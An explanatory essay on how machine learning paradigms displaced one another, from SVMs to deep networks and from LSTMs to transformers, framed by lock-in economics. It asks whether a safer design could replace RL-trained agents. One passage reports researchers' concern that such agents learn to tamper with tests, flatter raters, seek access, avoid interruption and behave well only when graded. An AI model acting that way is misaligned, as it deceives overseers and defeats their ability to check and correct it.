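# How new machine learning paradigms displaced old ones, and whether a safer design could displace AI agents trained by reinforcement learning

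## What it means for one machine learning paradigm to displace another

Machine learning is the branch of computer science in which programmers write a procedure that finds patterns in data, instead of writing the rules for a task themselves. Researchers have changed their preferred procedure several times. In the 2000s many of them worked with kernel methods, which classify a new example by measuring its similarity to stored ones, and in the 2010s most of them moved to deep neural networks. They later replaced neural networks that process a sentence word by word with the transformer, which processes all the words of a passage together. Developers switched mainly because the newer method scored better. It is an open question whether they would ever switch because the newer method was safer.

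Here, a paradigm is a way of building AI systems that most leading developers share, including its methods, tools and standards of success. The paradigm in general use is the incumbent, and one that might replace it is a challenger. Displacement means that leading developers start new work with the challenger. The old method need not disappear or be proven wrong. For example, support vector machines, the best-known kernel method, can still beat deep networks on small datasets.

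The term "paradigm" comes from Thomas Kuhn's *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962). Kuhn described long periods of "normal science", when researchers solve puzzles within an accepted framework, interrupted by revolutions, when findings that do not fit pile up and a new framework takes over. He also held that rival camps have no neutral standard for comparing frameworks, because each framework brings its own view of which problems matter. Dotan and Milli (2020), in *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning*, compare this with what they call model-types, such as deep networks or decision trees. Researchers committed to a model-type behave a little like Kuhn's scientists, because when it fails they adjust it or blame a shortage of data before they consider dropping it. But a model-type is not a theory, so an experiment can't refute it. Researchers in different camps can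 also run both methods on the same data and compare the scores, though they may still disagree about which data and which score to use. People also use "paradigm" for different things, and *AI Paradigms and AI Safety* (2020) separates artefacts, roughly the kinds of system people build, from the techniques they build them with.

### How developers train a language model

A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic operations. An input, such as a sentence turned into numbers, passes through layers that multiply it by adjustable numbers called weights, with a simple non-linear step between layers, to produce a prediction. The weights start out random, so the first predictions are useless. Training improves the weights by repeating a short procedure. The computer runs an example through the network and measures the error as a single number, the loss *L*. It then works backwards through the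 layers, a process called backpropagation, to calculate ∂*L*/∂*w*, the rate at which the loss would change if a weight *w* increased slightly. Finally, it adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the loss, replacing *w* with *w* − η·∂*L*/∂*w*, where η controls the size of the step.

The first stage of training a language model is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in an enormous collection of text. If the text is "the capital of France is Paris" and the model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.2, the loss for that prediction is −ln 0.2, or about 1.6. At a probability of 0.9, the loss is about 0.1. Nobody has to label the text, because it already contains the answers. Grammar, facts and some reasoning all help with prediction, so the model picks them up as the loss falls. The resulting model can continue text plausibly,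 but it doesn't necessarily do what a user asks.

In reinforcement learning (RL), a model learns from its own attempts. A person or a program scores each attempt, and training makes behaviour that earned reward more likely. If a model tries a programming problem eight times and two attempts pass the tests, the update raises the probability of the choices in those two and lowers it for the other six. Nobody has shown the model a correct solution, so it can find methods that no one wrote down. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the reward comes from a second model that developers have trained to predict which answers people prefer. In RL on checkable tasks, a program determines the reward, for instance by comparing the final answer with a known one or by running software tests.

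### Four layers, and today's incumbent

Machine learning systems can change at four levels. The lowest is hardware and software. Researchers moved neural network training from general-purpose processors to graphics processing units (GPUs) because GPUs are fast at matrix multiplication, which makes up most of the work. The second level is the network architecture, the pattern in which the network's layers connect. The switch to the transformer was a change in architecture. The third is the training objective, the quantity that training raises or lowers. A developer changes the objective by scoring a model on completed tasks instead of predicted text. The fourth is the system built around the model. The same model can answer questions in a chat window or run in a loop where software carries out its commands and feeds back the results.

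A change at one layer can leave the others intact. When developers added RL to language models, they kept the transformer and the GPUs. The transformer was itself a new architecture, but it ran on existing chips, and language models built on it could keep the old objective of predicting text. Such changes take comparatively little work. A developer who adopts a paradigm that needs a new chip, a new architecture and a new objective all at once has to rebuild nearly everything, and cannot tell which change caused any improvement.

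The incumbent paradigm in 2026 is the RL-trained agent. A developer pretrains a large transformer, trains it further by RL on human preferences and on tasks with checkable results, and then runs it as an agent. The model receives a goal, issues a command such as opening a file or running a program, reads the result, and continues for many steps until it stops or a person stops it.

Some researchers expect this recipe to produce goals that nobody chose. Reward depends only on what the check can detect, so a model that tampers with the tests or flatters the person rating it can get as much reward as one that did the job. Some habits, such as acquiring more access or avoiding interruption, increase reward on almost any long task, and training on many such tasks might strengthen them into general aims. A developer who looks only at behaviour would then struggle to tell a model with the intended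 goal from one that behaves well only when it expects to be graded. Researchers disagree about how likely this is, but the concern is the main reason anyone proposes replacing the recipe instead of patching it.

### Switching costs and lock-in

In economic terms, a switching cost is what a developer must spend, rebuild or give up to change paradigm. Lock-in occurs when past investment keeps a technology in use even if an alternative would be better. High switching costs alone do not amount to lock-in, because a good enough alternative can still be worth switching to.

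The best-known example is the typewriter keyboard. The economic historian Paul David (1985), in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, traced the layout to the 1870s, when the inventor Christopher Sholes rearranged the keys so that the metal typebars would jam less often. In 1880 there were probably not many more than 5,000 QWERTY machines in the United States, and rival designs without the jamming problem soon went on sale, some with more sensible layouts. But touch typing appeared in the late 1880s, and its teachers used QWERTY. David identified three features of what followed. Machines and typists' skills had to match (technical interrelatedness). Each new QWERTY typist made a QWERTY machine more useful to employers, and each new machine made the skill more useful to typists (economies of scale). Typists could not easily unlearn a layout, so the investment in learning it was close to irreversible.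 Other manufacturers could change their keyboards cheaply, so they adopted the layout typists already knew. August Dvorak patented a layout in 1932 that David considered better, and US Navy experiments suggested that retraining typists on it would pay for itself within ten days, but by David's account it had no chance of replacing QWERTY.

W. Brian Arthur's *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989) models the mechanism with two technologies, A and B, that have increasing returns, meaning that each becomes more attractive as more people adopt it. Newcomers arrive one at a time and choose once. Half of them prefer A and half prefer B, in random order. With numbers that Puffert's *Path Dependence* adapts from Arthur, a newcomer gets 10 from the technology they prefer and 8 from the other, and each payoff rises by 0.1 for every previous adopter of that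 technology. If *a* people have chosen A and *b* have chosen B, someone who prefers B gets 10 + 0.1*b* from B and 8 + 0.1*a* from A. Once *a* − *b* exceeds 20, A has the higher payoff even for this person, so everyone chooses A from then on.

Before that point, each arrival is equally likely to move the lead up or down by one. If people who are exactly indifferent follow their own taste, the race ends when one side leads by 21, which takes 441 arrivals on average. Each technology has an even chance of winning from a level start. If A gets ahead by ten, which can easily happen by luck alone, its chance of winning rises to 31 in 42, or about 74 percent.

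Neither technology is better overall in that version, so the outcome is arbitrary more than harmful. Arthur's other case is more troubling. Everyone has the same tastes, and B starts out worse but improves faster:

| Previous adopters | 0 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 | 60 | 70 | 80 | 90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff from A | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 | 14 | 15 | 16 | 17 | 18 | 19 |
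| Payoff from B | 4 | 7 | 10 | 13 | 16 | 19 | 22 | 25 | 28 | 31 |

The first adopter chooses A because its payoff is 10 and B's is 4. That makes A still more attractive to the next adopter, so nobody ever adopts B. If payoffs rise after every ten adoptions, 100 people who adopt A receive a total of 1,450, whereas they would have received 1,750 if they had all adopted B.

The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis have long argued that such results depend on what the model leaves out. In *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* they point out that if payoffs really rose like this, and people knew it, everyone would wait for somebody else to go first. More importantly, a firm that owned B could pay early adopters to take it and recover the money later. Going by the table, this might cost only about 90 in all. Paying a little over 6 to each of the first ten people and 3 to each of the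 next ten brings B level with A, and after ten more adopters B needs no help. The same campaign costs about 260 if fifty people have already settled on A, so a sponsor can break the lock-in, but it costs more the longer the sponsor waits.

Liebowitz and Margolis also distinguish three situations that are all called "path dependence." In the first, an early choice lasts but does no harm. In the second, the choice turns out badly, but nobody could have known better at the time. In the third, people knew of a better option that was feasible and worth its cost, and still failed to take it. Only the third would count against markets, and Liebowitz and Margolis wrote that there was no convincing documentation of it.

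Liebowitz and Margolis (1990) seriously weakened the keyboard story in *The Fable of the Keys*. They found virtually no evidence that QWERTY is inferior to Dvorak's layout, and the ergonomic studies they cite put Dvorak's advantage at two to six percent at most, though the ergonomics expert Donald Norman puts it nearer ten. Even QWERTY's origin looks less accidental than it did. Galbraith and Kay (2025), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, report that the words in a Mark Twain book would have made neighbouring typebars on an early machine strike in succession, which could jam them, 146 times with QWERTY and 2,358 times with Dvorak. This is relevant to why Sholes chose the layout in the 1870s, but much less relevant to why it became the industry's standard in the 1890s, when machines without the jamming problem were already on sale, or why it stayed after the typebars had gone.

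Home video is the clearest case of a market abandoning an early leader. Sony's Betamax had the American market almost to itself for nearly two years, but VHS outsold it within months of going on sale there in 1977 because a VHS tape could record for longer. There is also laboratory evidence that markets can avoid getting stuck. *More Evidence Against the QWERTY Effect* (Klein, 2009) quotes an experiment in which subjects went through sixty rounds of platform competition and never got stuck on the inferior platform. It is less clear how far this result applies to people who have spent years learning a skill or large sums on equipment.

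Harmful lock-in does seem to occur when those who would pay for a change are not those who would gain from it. British railways hauled coal in undersized wagons until the middle of the twentieth century. According to research that Puffert reports, larger modern wagons would have cut operating costs by about 56 percent. But collieries and other private owners held many of the wagons, regulation required the railways to carry them or pay compensation, and the savings would have stayed small until most of the fleet had changed. Cowan (1990) makes a related case about nuclear reactors. Liebowitz and Margolis can reply, correctly, that the change was too expensive under the rules of the day, and Puffert answers that the rules were a large part of the problem. The mechanism Liebowitz and Margolis propose for escaping lock-in requires someone who profits from the better technology and can pay for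 the switch. There may be no such person or firm for a safer AI system, because much of its benefit would go to people other than the firm that builds it.

Machine learning has the ingredients on David's list. Deep learning does best with large datasets, GPUs and software that automates backpropagation, and as Dotan and Milli observe, its popularity led companies to supply more of each. A challenger that cannot use these starts at a disadvantage whatever its merits, which the computer scientist Sara Hooker called the hardware lottery. Laboratories can still be tied to a paradigm even though they constantly replace their models. Similarly, none of the equipment from the first railways is still in service, but over half of the world's routes still have the gauge that George Stephenson carried over from a mining tramway, because new rails and wagons had to work with those already in use.

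Four questions therefore apply to any displacement in machine learning, and to any challenger that failed. First, which layer changed, and which stayed the same? Second, what did people have to spend, rebuild and give up to switch, and who bore the burden? Third, what evidence persuaded them? A benchmark, a shared test with fixed data and a fixed score, often matters a great deal, and the choice of benchmark can itself favour one side. Fourth, how long did the switch take? VHS overtook Betamax in America in months, while Britain's small coal wagons stayed in use for some thirty years after the economist Thorstein Veblen ridiculed them in 1915.

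## From kernel methods to deep networks

Around 2000, many machine learning researchers considered neural networks an old idea that had disappointed, and they preferred the support vector machine (SVM). Both methods go back to the Perceptron, which the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt developed in 1957 to sort images of 20 by 20 pixels into two classes. It computed a weighted sum of the pixels, chose a class according to whether the sum was positive, and corrected the weights after each mistake (Hardt and Recht, *Patterns, Predictions, and Actions*, 2021). This rule draws a flat boundary through the space of possible images. If any such boundary separates the training examples perfectly, the Perceptron will find one. Usually there are many, and it stops at the first it reaches.

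An SVM looks for the boundary with the widest margin, the gap between the boundary and the nearest examples on either side. Suppose each example *xᵢ* has a label *yᵢ* of +1 or −1, and the boundary is the set of points where *w·x* + *b* = 0. If we scale *w* and *b* so that the nearest examples score exactly +1 and −1, the distance between the two classes is 2/‖*w*‖, so the widest gap goes with the smallest *w*. Real classes overlap, so the SVM tolerates some violations at a price. It minimises

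½‖*w*‖² + *C* · Σ max(0, 1 − *yᵢ*(*w·xᵢ* + *b*)),

where the sum charges for every example that lies inside the margin or on the wrong side, and *C* sets the price.

No flat boundary can separate a class that sits inside a circle from one that surrounds it, but one can if we add the squares and products of the original measurements as new features, because a circle is a flat boundary in terms of *x₁*² and *x₂*². A 400-pixel image, however, already has 80,200 such squares and products. Training an SVM requires only the dot products between pairs of examples, and a kernel is a function *K*(*x*, *z*) that gives the dot product in the enlarged space without computing the new features. For example, if *K*(*x*, *z*) = (*x*·*z*)², with *x* = (1, 2) and *z* = (3, 1), the ordinary dot product is 5, so the kernel gives 25. Expanding each point into (*x₁*², √2·*x₁x₂*, *x₂*²) gives (1, 2√2, 4) and (9,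 3√2, 1), whose dot product is also 9 + 12 + 4 = 25. Another popular kernel, exp(−γ‖*x* − *z*‖²), corresponds to infinitely many features.

The trained classifier computes Σ *αᵢyᵢK*(*xᵢ*, *x*) + *b*. Each stored example *xᵢ* shifts the sum toward its own class, and shifts it more if it resembles the new example *x*. The examples with a weight *αᵢ* above zero are the support vectors.

SVMs were attractive partly because their training problem is convex. Any procedure that keeps improving the solution will reach the best one, so two laboratories with the same data and settings get the same classifier. Neural network training has no such guarantee, and its result depends on the random initial weights. Theorists could also use the margin to prove bounds on an SVM's errors on new data, even with an enormous number of features. And SVMs did well with a few hundred or a few thousand examples, which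 was often all the data available. Researchers joked that putting "neural networks" in a paper's title lowered its chances at NIPS, the Neural Information Processing Systems conference.

### The cost of comparing every pair

A kernel method compares each training example with every other one, and these comparisons form a table called the kernel matrix. For 1,000 images, the matrix has a million entries and fits easily in memory. For 1.2 million images, it has 1.44 trillion entries, or about 5.8 terabytes at four bytes each. Because the matrix is symmetric, software can store only half of it, and it can also recompute entries instead of storing them, but doubling the number of images still quadruples the number of pairs to compare.

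The number 1.2 million comes from ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs whose organisers ran an annual contest from 2010. By 2012 the leading vision groups avoided the kernel matrix by computing a long list of hand-designed features for each image and training a linear classifier on the list, so the work grew only in proportion to the number of images. The Oxford group, whose method is described in ImageNet (2012), described small patches all over each image by their local edge directions (a method called SIFT) and by their colours. It then summarised how the patches differed from a set of 1,024 typical patterns, using a format called a Fisher vector. This produced 135,000 numbers for each type of description, and the group trained linear SVMs on them. The Fisher vector came out of research on kernels, and it writes out the features that a kernel leaves implicit.

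A group from Jena, which competed in a smaller task on dog breeds, noted that a linear classifier is extremely fast but less able to tell classes apart. The group added an approximation of a kernel to recover some of that ability. Training on 20,500 images took just under four hours and 70 gigabytes of memory.

So, strictly speaking, deep networks in vision displaced linear SVMs that used hand-designed features. The theory that made SVMs respectable did not cover those features, though much of the systems' accuracy depended on them. In *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning* (Goldblum, Anandkumar and colleagues, 2023), the computer scientist Zachary Lipton recalled that theorists talked as if learning algorithms were the whole field, whereas practitioners held that one great hand-made feature mattered far more than any difference between algorithms.

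### A new component in speech recognisers

Neural networks made an early return in speech recognition, where they could work as part of an existing system. Speech recognisers of the time cut audio into short frames. A hidden Markov model represented each word as a chain of states, roughly the beginning, middle and end of each sound, with probabilities for staying in a state or moving to the next. A separate Gaussian mixture model estimated how well each state fitted a frame by describing the state's typical sounds as a set of bell-shaped clusters.

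*Deep Neural Networks for Acoustic Modeling in Speech Recognition* (Hinton, Deng and colleagues, 2012) presented the shared views of four research groups that had replaced the Gaussian mixtures with deep networks but kept the hidden Markov model. The networks took several frames of audio at once and gave a probability for each state. The hidden Markov model uses the probability of the audio given the state. By Bayes' rule, this is proportional to P(state | audio) / P(state), so engineers could divide the network's output by how common the state was and pass the result to the hidden Markov model. Deep networks beat Gaussian mixtures on a variety of speech benchmarks, sometimes by a large margin.

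Researchers could keep the pronunciation dictionary, the model of likely word sequences and the search for the best sentence, so switching took little work. This also made the evidence easy to interpret, because they could run the same test on two recognisers that differed in only one component.

### AlexNet

In vision, the network replaced both the features and the classifier. Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto entered the 2012 ImageNet contest with a network now known as AlexNet. Entrants gave five guesses per image from a list of 1,000 categories, and an answer was wrong if none of the five was the correct label. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* describes AlexNet, which took in raw pixels and had 60 million weights in eight layers. The first five layers were convolutional. A convolutional layer slides small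 filters over the image, so a filter for a certain kind of edge can detect that edge anywhere in the image. The first layer had 96 filters, each covering 11 by 11 pixels in three colours, for a total of 34,848 weights, whereas a single neuron connected to every value in a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels would need 150,528.

The group made several other choices to get such a large network to train. Earlier networks passed each neuron's output through an S-shaped curve that is almost flat at both ends, where the error signal used in backpropagation nearly vanishes. AlexNet used max(0, *x*), which has a constant slope for positive inputs, and networks of this kind trained several times faster. A network of this size could memorise even 1.2 million images, so the group also trained it on random crops and mirror images of them. They used a technique called dropout in two of the layers, switching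 off each neuron with probability one half at every step so that no neuron could depend on particular others.

They trained the network for five to six days on two Nvidia GTX 580 graphics cards with 3 gigabytes of memory each. According to the Computer History Museum's *CHM Releases AlexNet Source Code*, the cards were in a home computer. The network was too big for one card, so the group put half of the filters on each and let the cards exchange data only at certain layers.

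| Team in the 2012 contest | Method | Error (five guesses) |
|---|---|---|
| Toronto, with extra training images | Deep convolutional network | 15.3% |
| Toronto, supplied images only | Deep convolutional network | 16.4% |
| ISI (Tokyo) | Linear classifiers on four kinds of Fisher vector | 26.2% |
| Oxford | Linear SVMs on Fisher vectors, plus object detectors | 27.0% |
| Xerox and INRIA | Linear SVMs on Fisher vectors | 27.1% |
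| Amsterdam | SVMs on colour features | 29.6% |

In the like-for-like comparison, AlexNet had an error of 16.4 percent and the runner-up 26.2 percent. Three strong groups using variants of the older method finished within a point of one another, about ten points behind the network. The best entry of 2011, when nobody had submitted a deep network, had an error of 25.8 percent. The categories changed somewhat between years, but the older method seems to have had little room left to improve. A later analysis by ImageNet (2013) found that AlexNet beat the runner-up on nearly all categories, so its lead did not depend on a few easy ones.

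Krizhevsky presented the work at a vision conference in Florence in October 2012. The Computer History Museum reports that veteran researchers were not convinced, although Yann LeCun, who had pioneered convolutional networks, called it a turning point. The doubters reasonably questioned whether success at labelling whole images would extend to locating objects within them, and whether other groups could repeat a result that depended on so many delicate choices. They tested both points in their own laboratories and settled them within a year or two. Ross Girshick and colleagues adapted the network to find objects in PASCAL VOC, an older and better-established contest, and got the best results there too. Dotan and Milli note that by 2014 nearly all ImageNet entries were deep networks.

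The equipment for this switch was cheap. A group needed two gaming graphics cards and some code, and the Toronto group gave its code away. The change in skills was harder, because people who had spent years designing features had to let a network learn them and give up the assurance that training would find the best solution.

### Why it took until 2012

Little in AlexNet was new in principle. LeCun and colleagues had trained a convolutional network by backpropagation in 1989. In *The Hardware Lottery*, Hooker (2020) calls the long gap between the two the "lost decades" and attributes it largely to unsuitable machines. The gap is her main example of a hardware lottery, in which an idea wins because it suits the available tools rather than because it is better than the alternatives. The general-purpose processor (CPU) in an ordinary computer can follow any complicated list of instructions,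 but it must fetch data from memory through a narrow channel. Multiplying large matrices takes a vast number of simple, independent sums, so a CPU spends much of its time waiting for data.

Engineers built special machines for AI in the 1980s and 1990s. Most of them suited programs that reason with logical rules, then the dominant approach. The chips designed for neural networks died out because too few people bought them to pay for new versions. Nvidia and its competitors had enough buyers for their GPUs because people used them to play video games. GPUs also suited neural networks, because drawing a scene and running a neural network both take thousands of simple calculations at once. Hooker notes that in 2012 researchers at Google used 16,000 CPU cores to train a network that learned to recognise cats, and that a year later another group did the same task with two CPU cores and four GPUs.

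Software mattered too. Until the mid-1990s, AI students had to learn LISP or Prolog, languages made for logical rules and awkward for neural networks. Packages designed for neural networks, such as Torch, appeared only in the early 2000s.

Hardware explains much of the delay, though probably not all of it. In a prologue written about four years later, the Toronto group blamed a shortage of labelled data as well as a shortage of computing power, and faster chips would not have supplied the labels. GPUs also helped kernel methods, because filling in a kernel matrix is mostly matrix multiplication too. But doubling the number of images doubles the work in each pass of a network's training, while it quadruples the number of entries in a kernel matrix. Cheap computation and a large dataset arrived at about the same time, and neural networks could use both.

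There is better evidence that bad luck delayed neural networks than that they didn't deserve to win, which the word "lottery" might also suggest. They won clearly once hardware could run them. It is much harder to know which ideas are losing today because of hardware, and Hooker concedes that it is hard to test how an idea would have done on different hardware. She expects the problem to get worse. A new generation of chips typically takes two to three years and $30–80 million to develop, and manufacturers now design for the matrix multiplications of existing networks. A design that needs different operations, as capsule networks did, can run tolerably on CPUs but very badly on the chips commonly used for machine learning.

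### How a contest settled the argument

Around the time of AlexNet's victory, the leading computer vision conference rejected a paper by LeCun and collaborators. According to the Toronto group's prologue, the reviewers objected that it used neural networks and so gave no insight into how to design a vision system. A higher score could not have answered that objection, because the reviewers wanted an explanation and LeCun's group offered a method that worked. This resembles the disputes Kuhn described, in which each side applies the standard that its own approach meets.

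With the contest, that decision was no longer up to the reviewers. The format dates from the late 1980s, when DARPA, the US military's research agency, wanted to know whether the projects it funded were making progress. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2026) describes DARPA's solution, the common task framework, in which organisers define a specific prediction problem, publish a training set, hold back other data for the test, and rank everyone by the same score. Before benchmarks spread, researchers had relied on demonstrations and personal acquaintance. In *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past* (2023), an interview study of language researchers, one veteran recalls the performance metric as "Oh my God it does that? No machine ever did that before." That could work when everybody at a conference knew everybody else, but it left a newcomer with an unfashionable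 method very little evidence to offer.

Hinton's group was already well known, but its members were outsiders in computer vision. One sceptic in the field had told Hinton that vision researchers would be persuaded only by results on the real-world datasets they used themselves. ImageNet supplied such a dataset. The contestants did not have the test labels, so they could not tune their systems to the answers. Reviewers can always suspect that a new method has been compared with a weak version of the old one, but here they had no grounds to, because the other teams had every incentive to get the best out of the older method.

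Dotan and Milli point out that Jürgen Schmidhuber's team had won four computer vision competitions with deep networks between May 2011 and September 2012, but those wins had much less effect than the ImageNet win. They think ImageNet mattered more partly because of its size. PASCAL VOC had 20 categories and 19,737 images in 2010, while ImageNet had 1,000 categories and over 1.4 million images. Researchers took success on ImageNet as a sign that the method would work on other problems.

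Later tests suggest that this was a good bet, with some limits. Statisticians advise keeping test data in reserve, but vision researchers competed on ImageNet for years and could have ended up with methods that suited its images and little else. Freiesleben and Zezulka review several checks on this. When one group collected new images by the original procedure, well-known models did 11 to 14 percent worse, but their ranking stayed the same. In another study, 16 models trained on ImageNet kept almost the same order on other image collections, though their scores often changed substantially. Small corruptions of an image could also cause sharp drops. ImageNet was therefore reliable for comparing methods of classifying photographs, but poor for judging how far to trust the best one in unfamiliar conditions.

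### What the score left out

Success on benchmarks united researchers around one approach, and some think it has kept them there too long. Koch and Peterson (2024), in *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*, use interviews and computational analyses to trace today's focus on ever-larger deep networks back to the turn towards benchmarks in the 1980s. They accept that benchmarks let the field absorb talent quickly and gave clear signals of progress. But they argue that rewarding gains in predictive accuracy gives researchers little reason to explore anything that would lower accuracy at first, and that this has held back work on long-standing weaknesses such as poor explainability, ethical harms and energy use. *The Social Structure of Scientific Evaluation* contrasts benchmarking with the slower way other sciences reach agreement, through peer review and citation, in which several values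 count at once.

AlexNet complicates the argument, because in 2012 a benchmark result did break up a consensus. But by then the method could already win. If the Toronto group had entered a convolutional network in 1995, with the computers and data of the time, it would probably have lost to hand-designed features and confirmed what the sceptics believed. A benchmark helps a challenger that scores better immediately, but not one that might score better after ten years of investment or whose advantage the score does not measure.

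Dotan and Milli take the second point further. They argue that ImageNet revealed the better method but also moved the field towards judging methods where data and computation are plentiful, which is where deep networks do best. Before 2012 the computation used for leading results doubled about every two years, and afterwards about every three and a half months. They also argue that the choice of test carries social and political values, whether or not anyone intends it. Methods that need many GPUs favour rich companies and use a lot of energy, and those that need huge datasets encourage the collection of personal information. Someone who puts privacy first could reasonably prefer a less accurate method that needs less data.

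AlexNet was still far better with the task and data it was given, and even researchers with other priorities could see that. The argument concerns what people concluded from its victory. A contest that allowed only 20 training images per category, or scored entries on how well a person could check their reasoning, might have had a different winner, and the field might then have bought different equipment and trained its students differently. Current benchmarks have the same problem. Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, reviewed about 100 critical studies and concluded that commercial and competitive pressures often put top performance ahead of wider social concerns.

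### The researchers who stayed with their topics

Deep networks took over vision contests within two years, but people change their research more slowly. *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (Bao, Lu and Li, 2026; first posted in 2025) followed 5,359 researchers who had published between 2003 and 2012 at NeurIPS (then called NIPS) or ICML, the two leading machine learning conferences, and tracked their papers there up to 2022. For each year, the study used a language model to score, from 0 to 100, how closely a researcher's new titles and abstracts resembled their earlier ones, and called this score persistence. It measured impact by where a paper's citations ranked among all papers at the same conference in the same year. Its statistical model compares each researcher with themselves in other years, and adjusts for previous success and for the number, standing and familiarity of co-authors.

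After 2013, a researcher whose persistence was ten points higher published about 0.28 more papers a year at these conferences, but their papers ranked about 1.8 percentile points lower in citations. There was no sign of this citation gap before 2013. It stayed close to zero until 2015 and grew to about 2.8 points by 2022. The researchers who had published the most and those in large, long-standing teams moved the least. This fits the idea that researchers with a productive line of work publish fewer papers if they leave it, and wait years for the reward.

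The effect is modest and might not be causal. A declining topic would lower the citations of anyone who stayed with it, and Bao and colleagues estimate that topic popularity accounts for about a fifth of the penalty. They also matched 926 pairs of researchers who had similar records before 2013 but differed in persistence afterwards. The persistent ones published about 0.84 more papers a year, and their citation rank was only about one point lower, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Persistence here means similarity to one's own past work, whatever the topic, so someone who worked on neural networks in 2008 and never stopped would count as highly persistent. Researchers whose early work was closest to deep learning did tend to move slightly less from that work, and they published more after 2013.

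In 2013 LeCun, Yoshua Bengio and others founded the International Conference on Learning Representations, dedicated to deep learning. Over the following decade, the topics at NeurIPS and ICML grew more similar to those at the new conference. Researchers could still publish on kernels, but their audience was increasingly interested in other topics.

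## From recurrent networks to transformers

In the mid-2010s, most researchers who applied deep networks to language used recurrent networks, which process a text one word at a time and carry a running summary forward. By 2018, nearly every entrant in a leading translation contest had switched to the transformer. Researchers changed only the architecture and its training recipe, keeping their GPUs, their training data, backpropagation and the score they used to judge translations.

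### One word after another

A recurrent network represents the word at position *t* as a list of numbers, the vector *xₜ*. It also keeps a second vector, the hidden state *hₜ*, which summarises the text so far. In the simplest version,

*hₜ* = tanh(*W xₜ* + *R hₜ₋₁* + *b*).

The matrix *W* acts on the new word and *R* acts on the previous summary. The vector *b* is a constant offset, and tanh maps every number to between −1 and 1. Training determines the values of *W*, *R* and *b*. The network uses the same values at every position, so it can handle a text of any length. A final layer turns *hₜ* into a probability for each possible next word.

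Recurrent networks have trouble with long texts. In backpropagation, the error signal travels back through every step, and each step multiplies it by some factor. If the factor is 0.9, about 0.00003 of the signal is left after 100 steps, so the network learns almost nothing about how an early word affects a late one. If the factor is well above 1, the signal explodes.

Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber published a remedy in 1997, the long short-term memory network (LSTM). It adds a cell state *cₜ*, which can carry information over many steps with little change. At each word, the network computes four vectors in the form *W xₜ* + *R hₜ₋₁* + *b*, each with its own weights. Three of them are gates, and a function σ squeezes their values to between 0 and 1. The forget gate *fₜ* sets how much of the old cell state to keep, the input gate *iₜ* how much new material to add, and the output gate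 *oₜ* how much of the result to pass on. The fourth vector, *zₜ*, is the new material. In the notation of Pöppel, Beck and Hochreiter (2024), in *FlashRNN*, the update is

*cₜ* = σ(*fₜ*)·*cₜ₋₁* + σ(*iₜ*)·tanh(*zₜ*)

*hₜ* = σ(*oₜ*)·tanh(*cₜ*).

Suppose one number in the cell state is 0.8. After squeezing, the forget gate is 0.9, the input gate is 0.1 and the new material is −0.5. The new value is 0.9 × 0.8 − 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.67. If the output gate is 0.5, the network passes on 0.5 × tanh(0.67), or about 0.29. As long as the forget gate stays close to 1, the stored number and the error signal persist for many steps.

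The products *W xₜ* depend only on the words, so a computer can calculate them for the whole text at once. The products *R hₜ₋₁* must be calculated one after another, because each uses the result of the previous step. Training on a 1,000-word text therefore takes 1,000 consecutive steps forward, then another 1,000 backward for backpropagation. These steps can't be merged by simple algebra, because each one applies a nonlinear function such as tanh.

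### Training a large recurrent system

This made large recurrent systems slow to train. The LSTM translation system in *Sequence to Sequence Learning with Neural Networks* (2014) processed about 1,700 words per second on one GPU. That was too slow, so its designers ran each layer on a separate GPU in an eight-GPU machine, and training still took about ten days.

Google introduced a much larger system, GNMT, into its translation service in 2016. *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (Wu, Schuster et al., 2016) describes an encoder that turns the source sentence into vectors and a decoder that produces the translation word by word, with eight LSTM layers in each. Google put each layer on its own GPU, so that one layer could start on the first word while the layer below worked on the second. A layer that runs through the sentence in both directions gives each word context from both sides,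 but the next layer can't start until both passes are complete, so Google used only one. For English to French, training took about six days on 96 Nvidia K80 GPUs. About three more days of reinforcement learning raised the automatic score, but human raters saw no improvement.

Researchers were still investing heavily in recurrent translation systems shortly before the transformer appeared. In March 2017, *Massive Exploration of Neural Machine Translation Architectures* (Britz, Goldie and colleagues, 2017) reported several hundred training runs, totaling more than 250,000 GPU hours, to find the best settings.

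### Attention

GNMT already contained attention, the mechanism that would replace recurrence. Attention gives a network direct access to every position in a text, so it doesn't have to rely on one running summary. *Effective Approaches to Attention-based Neural Machine Translation* (Luong, Pham and Manning, 2015) reported that adding attention to a recurrent system gained up to 5.0 points on BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 that measures how many short word sequences a translation shares with a human one. For the next two years, the leading systems combined recurrence and attention.

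Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, removed the recurrent part and called the result the transformer. Its central formula is

Attention(*Q*, *K*, *V*) = softmax(*QKᵀ* / √*dₖ*) *V*.

The network multiplies each word's vector by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value. Roughly, the query represents the kind of information that would be useful at that position, the key represents the kind available there, and the value is the information itself. *Q*, *K* and *V* contain the queries, keys and values, with one row per word. The product *QKᵀ* (the *T* means that rows and columns of *K* swap places) contains the dot product of every query with every key, so 1,000 words give a table of a million scores. *dₖ* is the number of entries in each key. Longer keys tend to give larger dot products, which would leave almost no error signal to learn from,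 so the network divides the scores by √*dₖ*. Softmax then raises *e* to the power of each score and divides each result by its row's total to give positive weights that add up to 1 in each row. Multiplying these weights by *V* gives each word a weighted average of all the values.

For example, suppose keys have four entries and a query's dot products with three keys are 4, 2 and 0. Dividing by √4 gives 2, 1 and 0, and softmax gives weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The word's new vector is about 0.67 times the first value plus 0.24 times the second plus 0.09 times the third.

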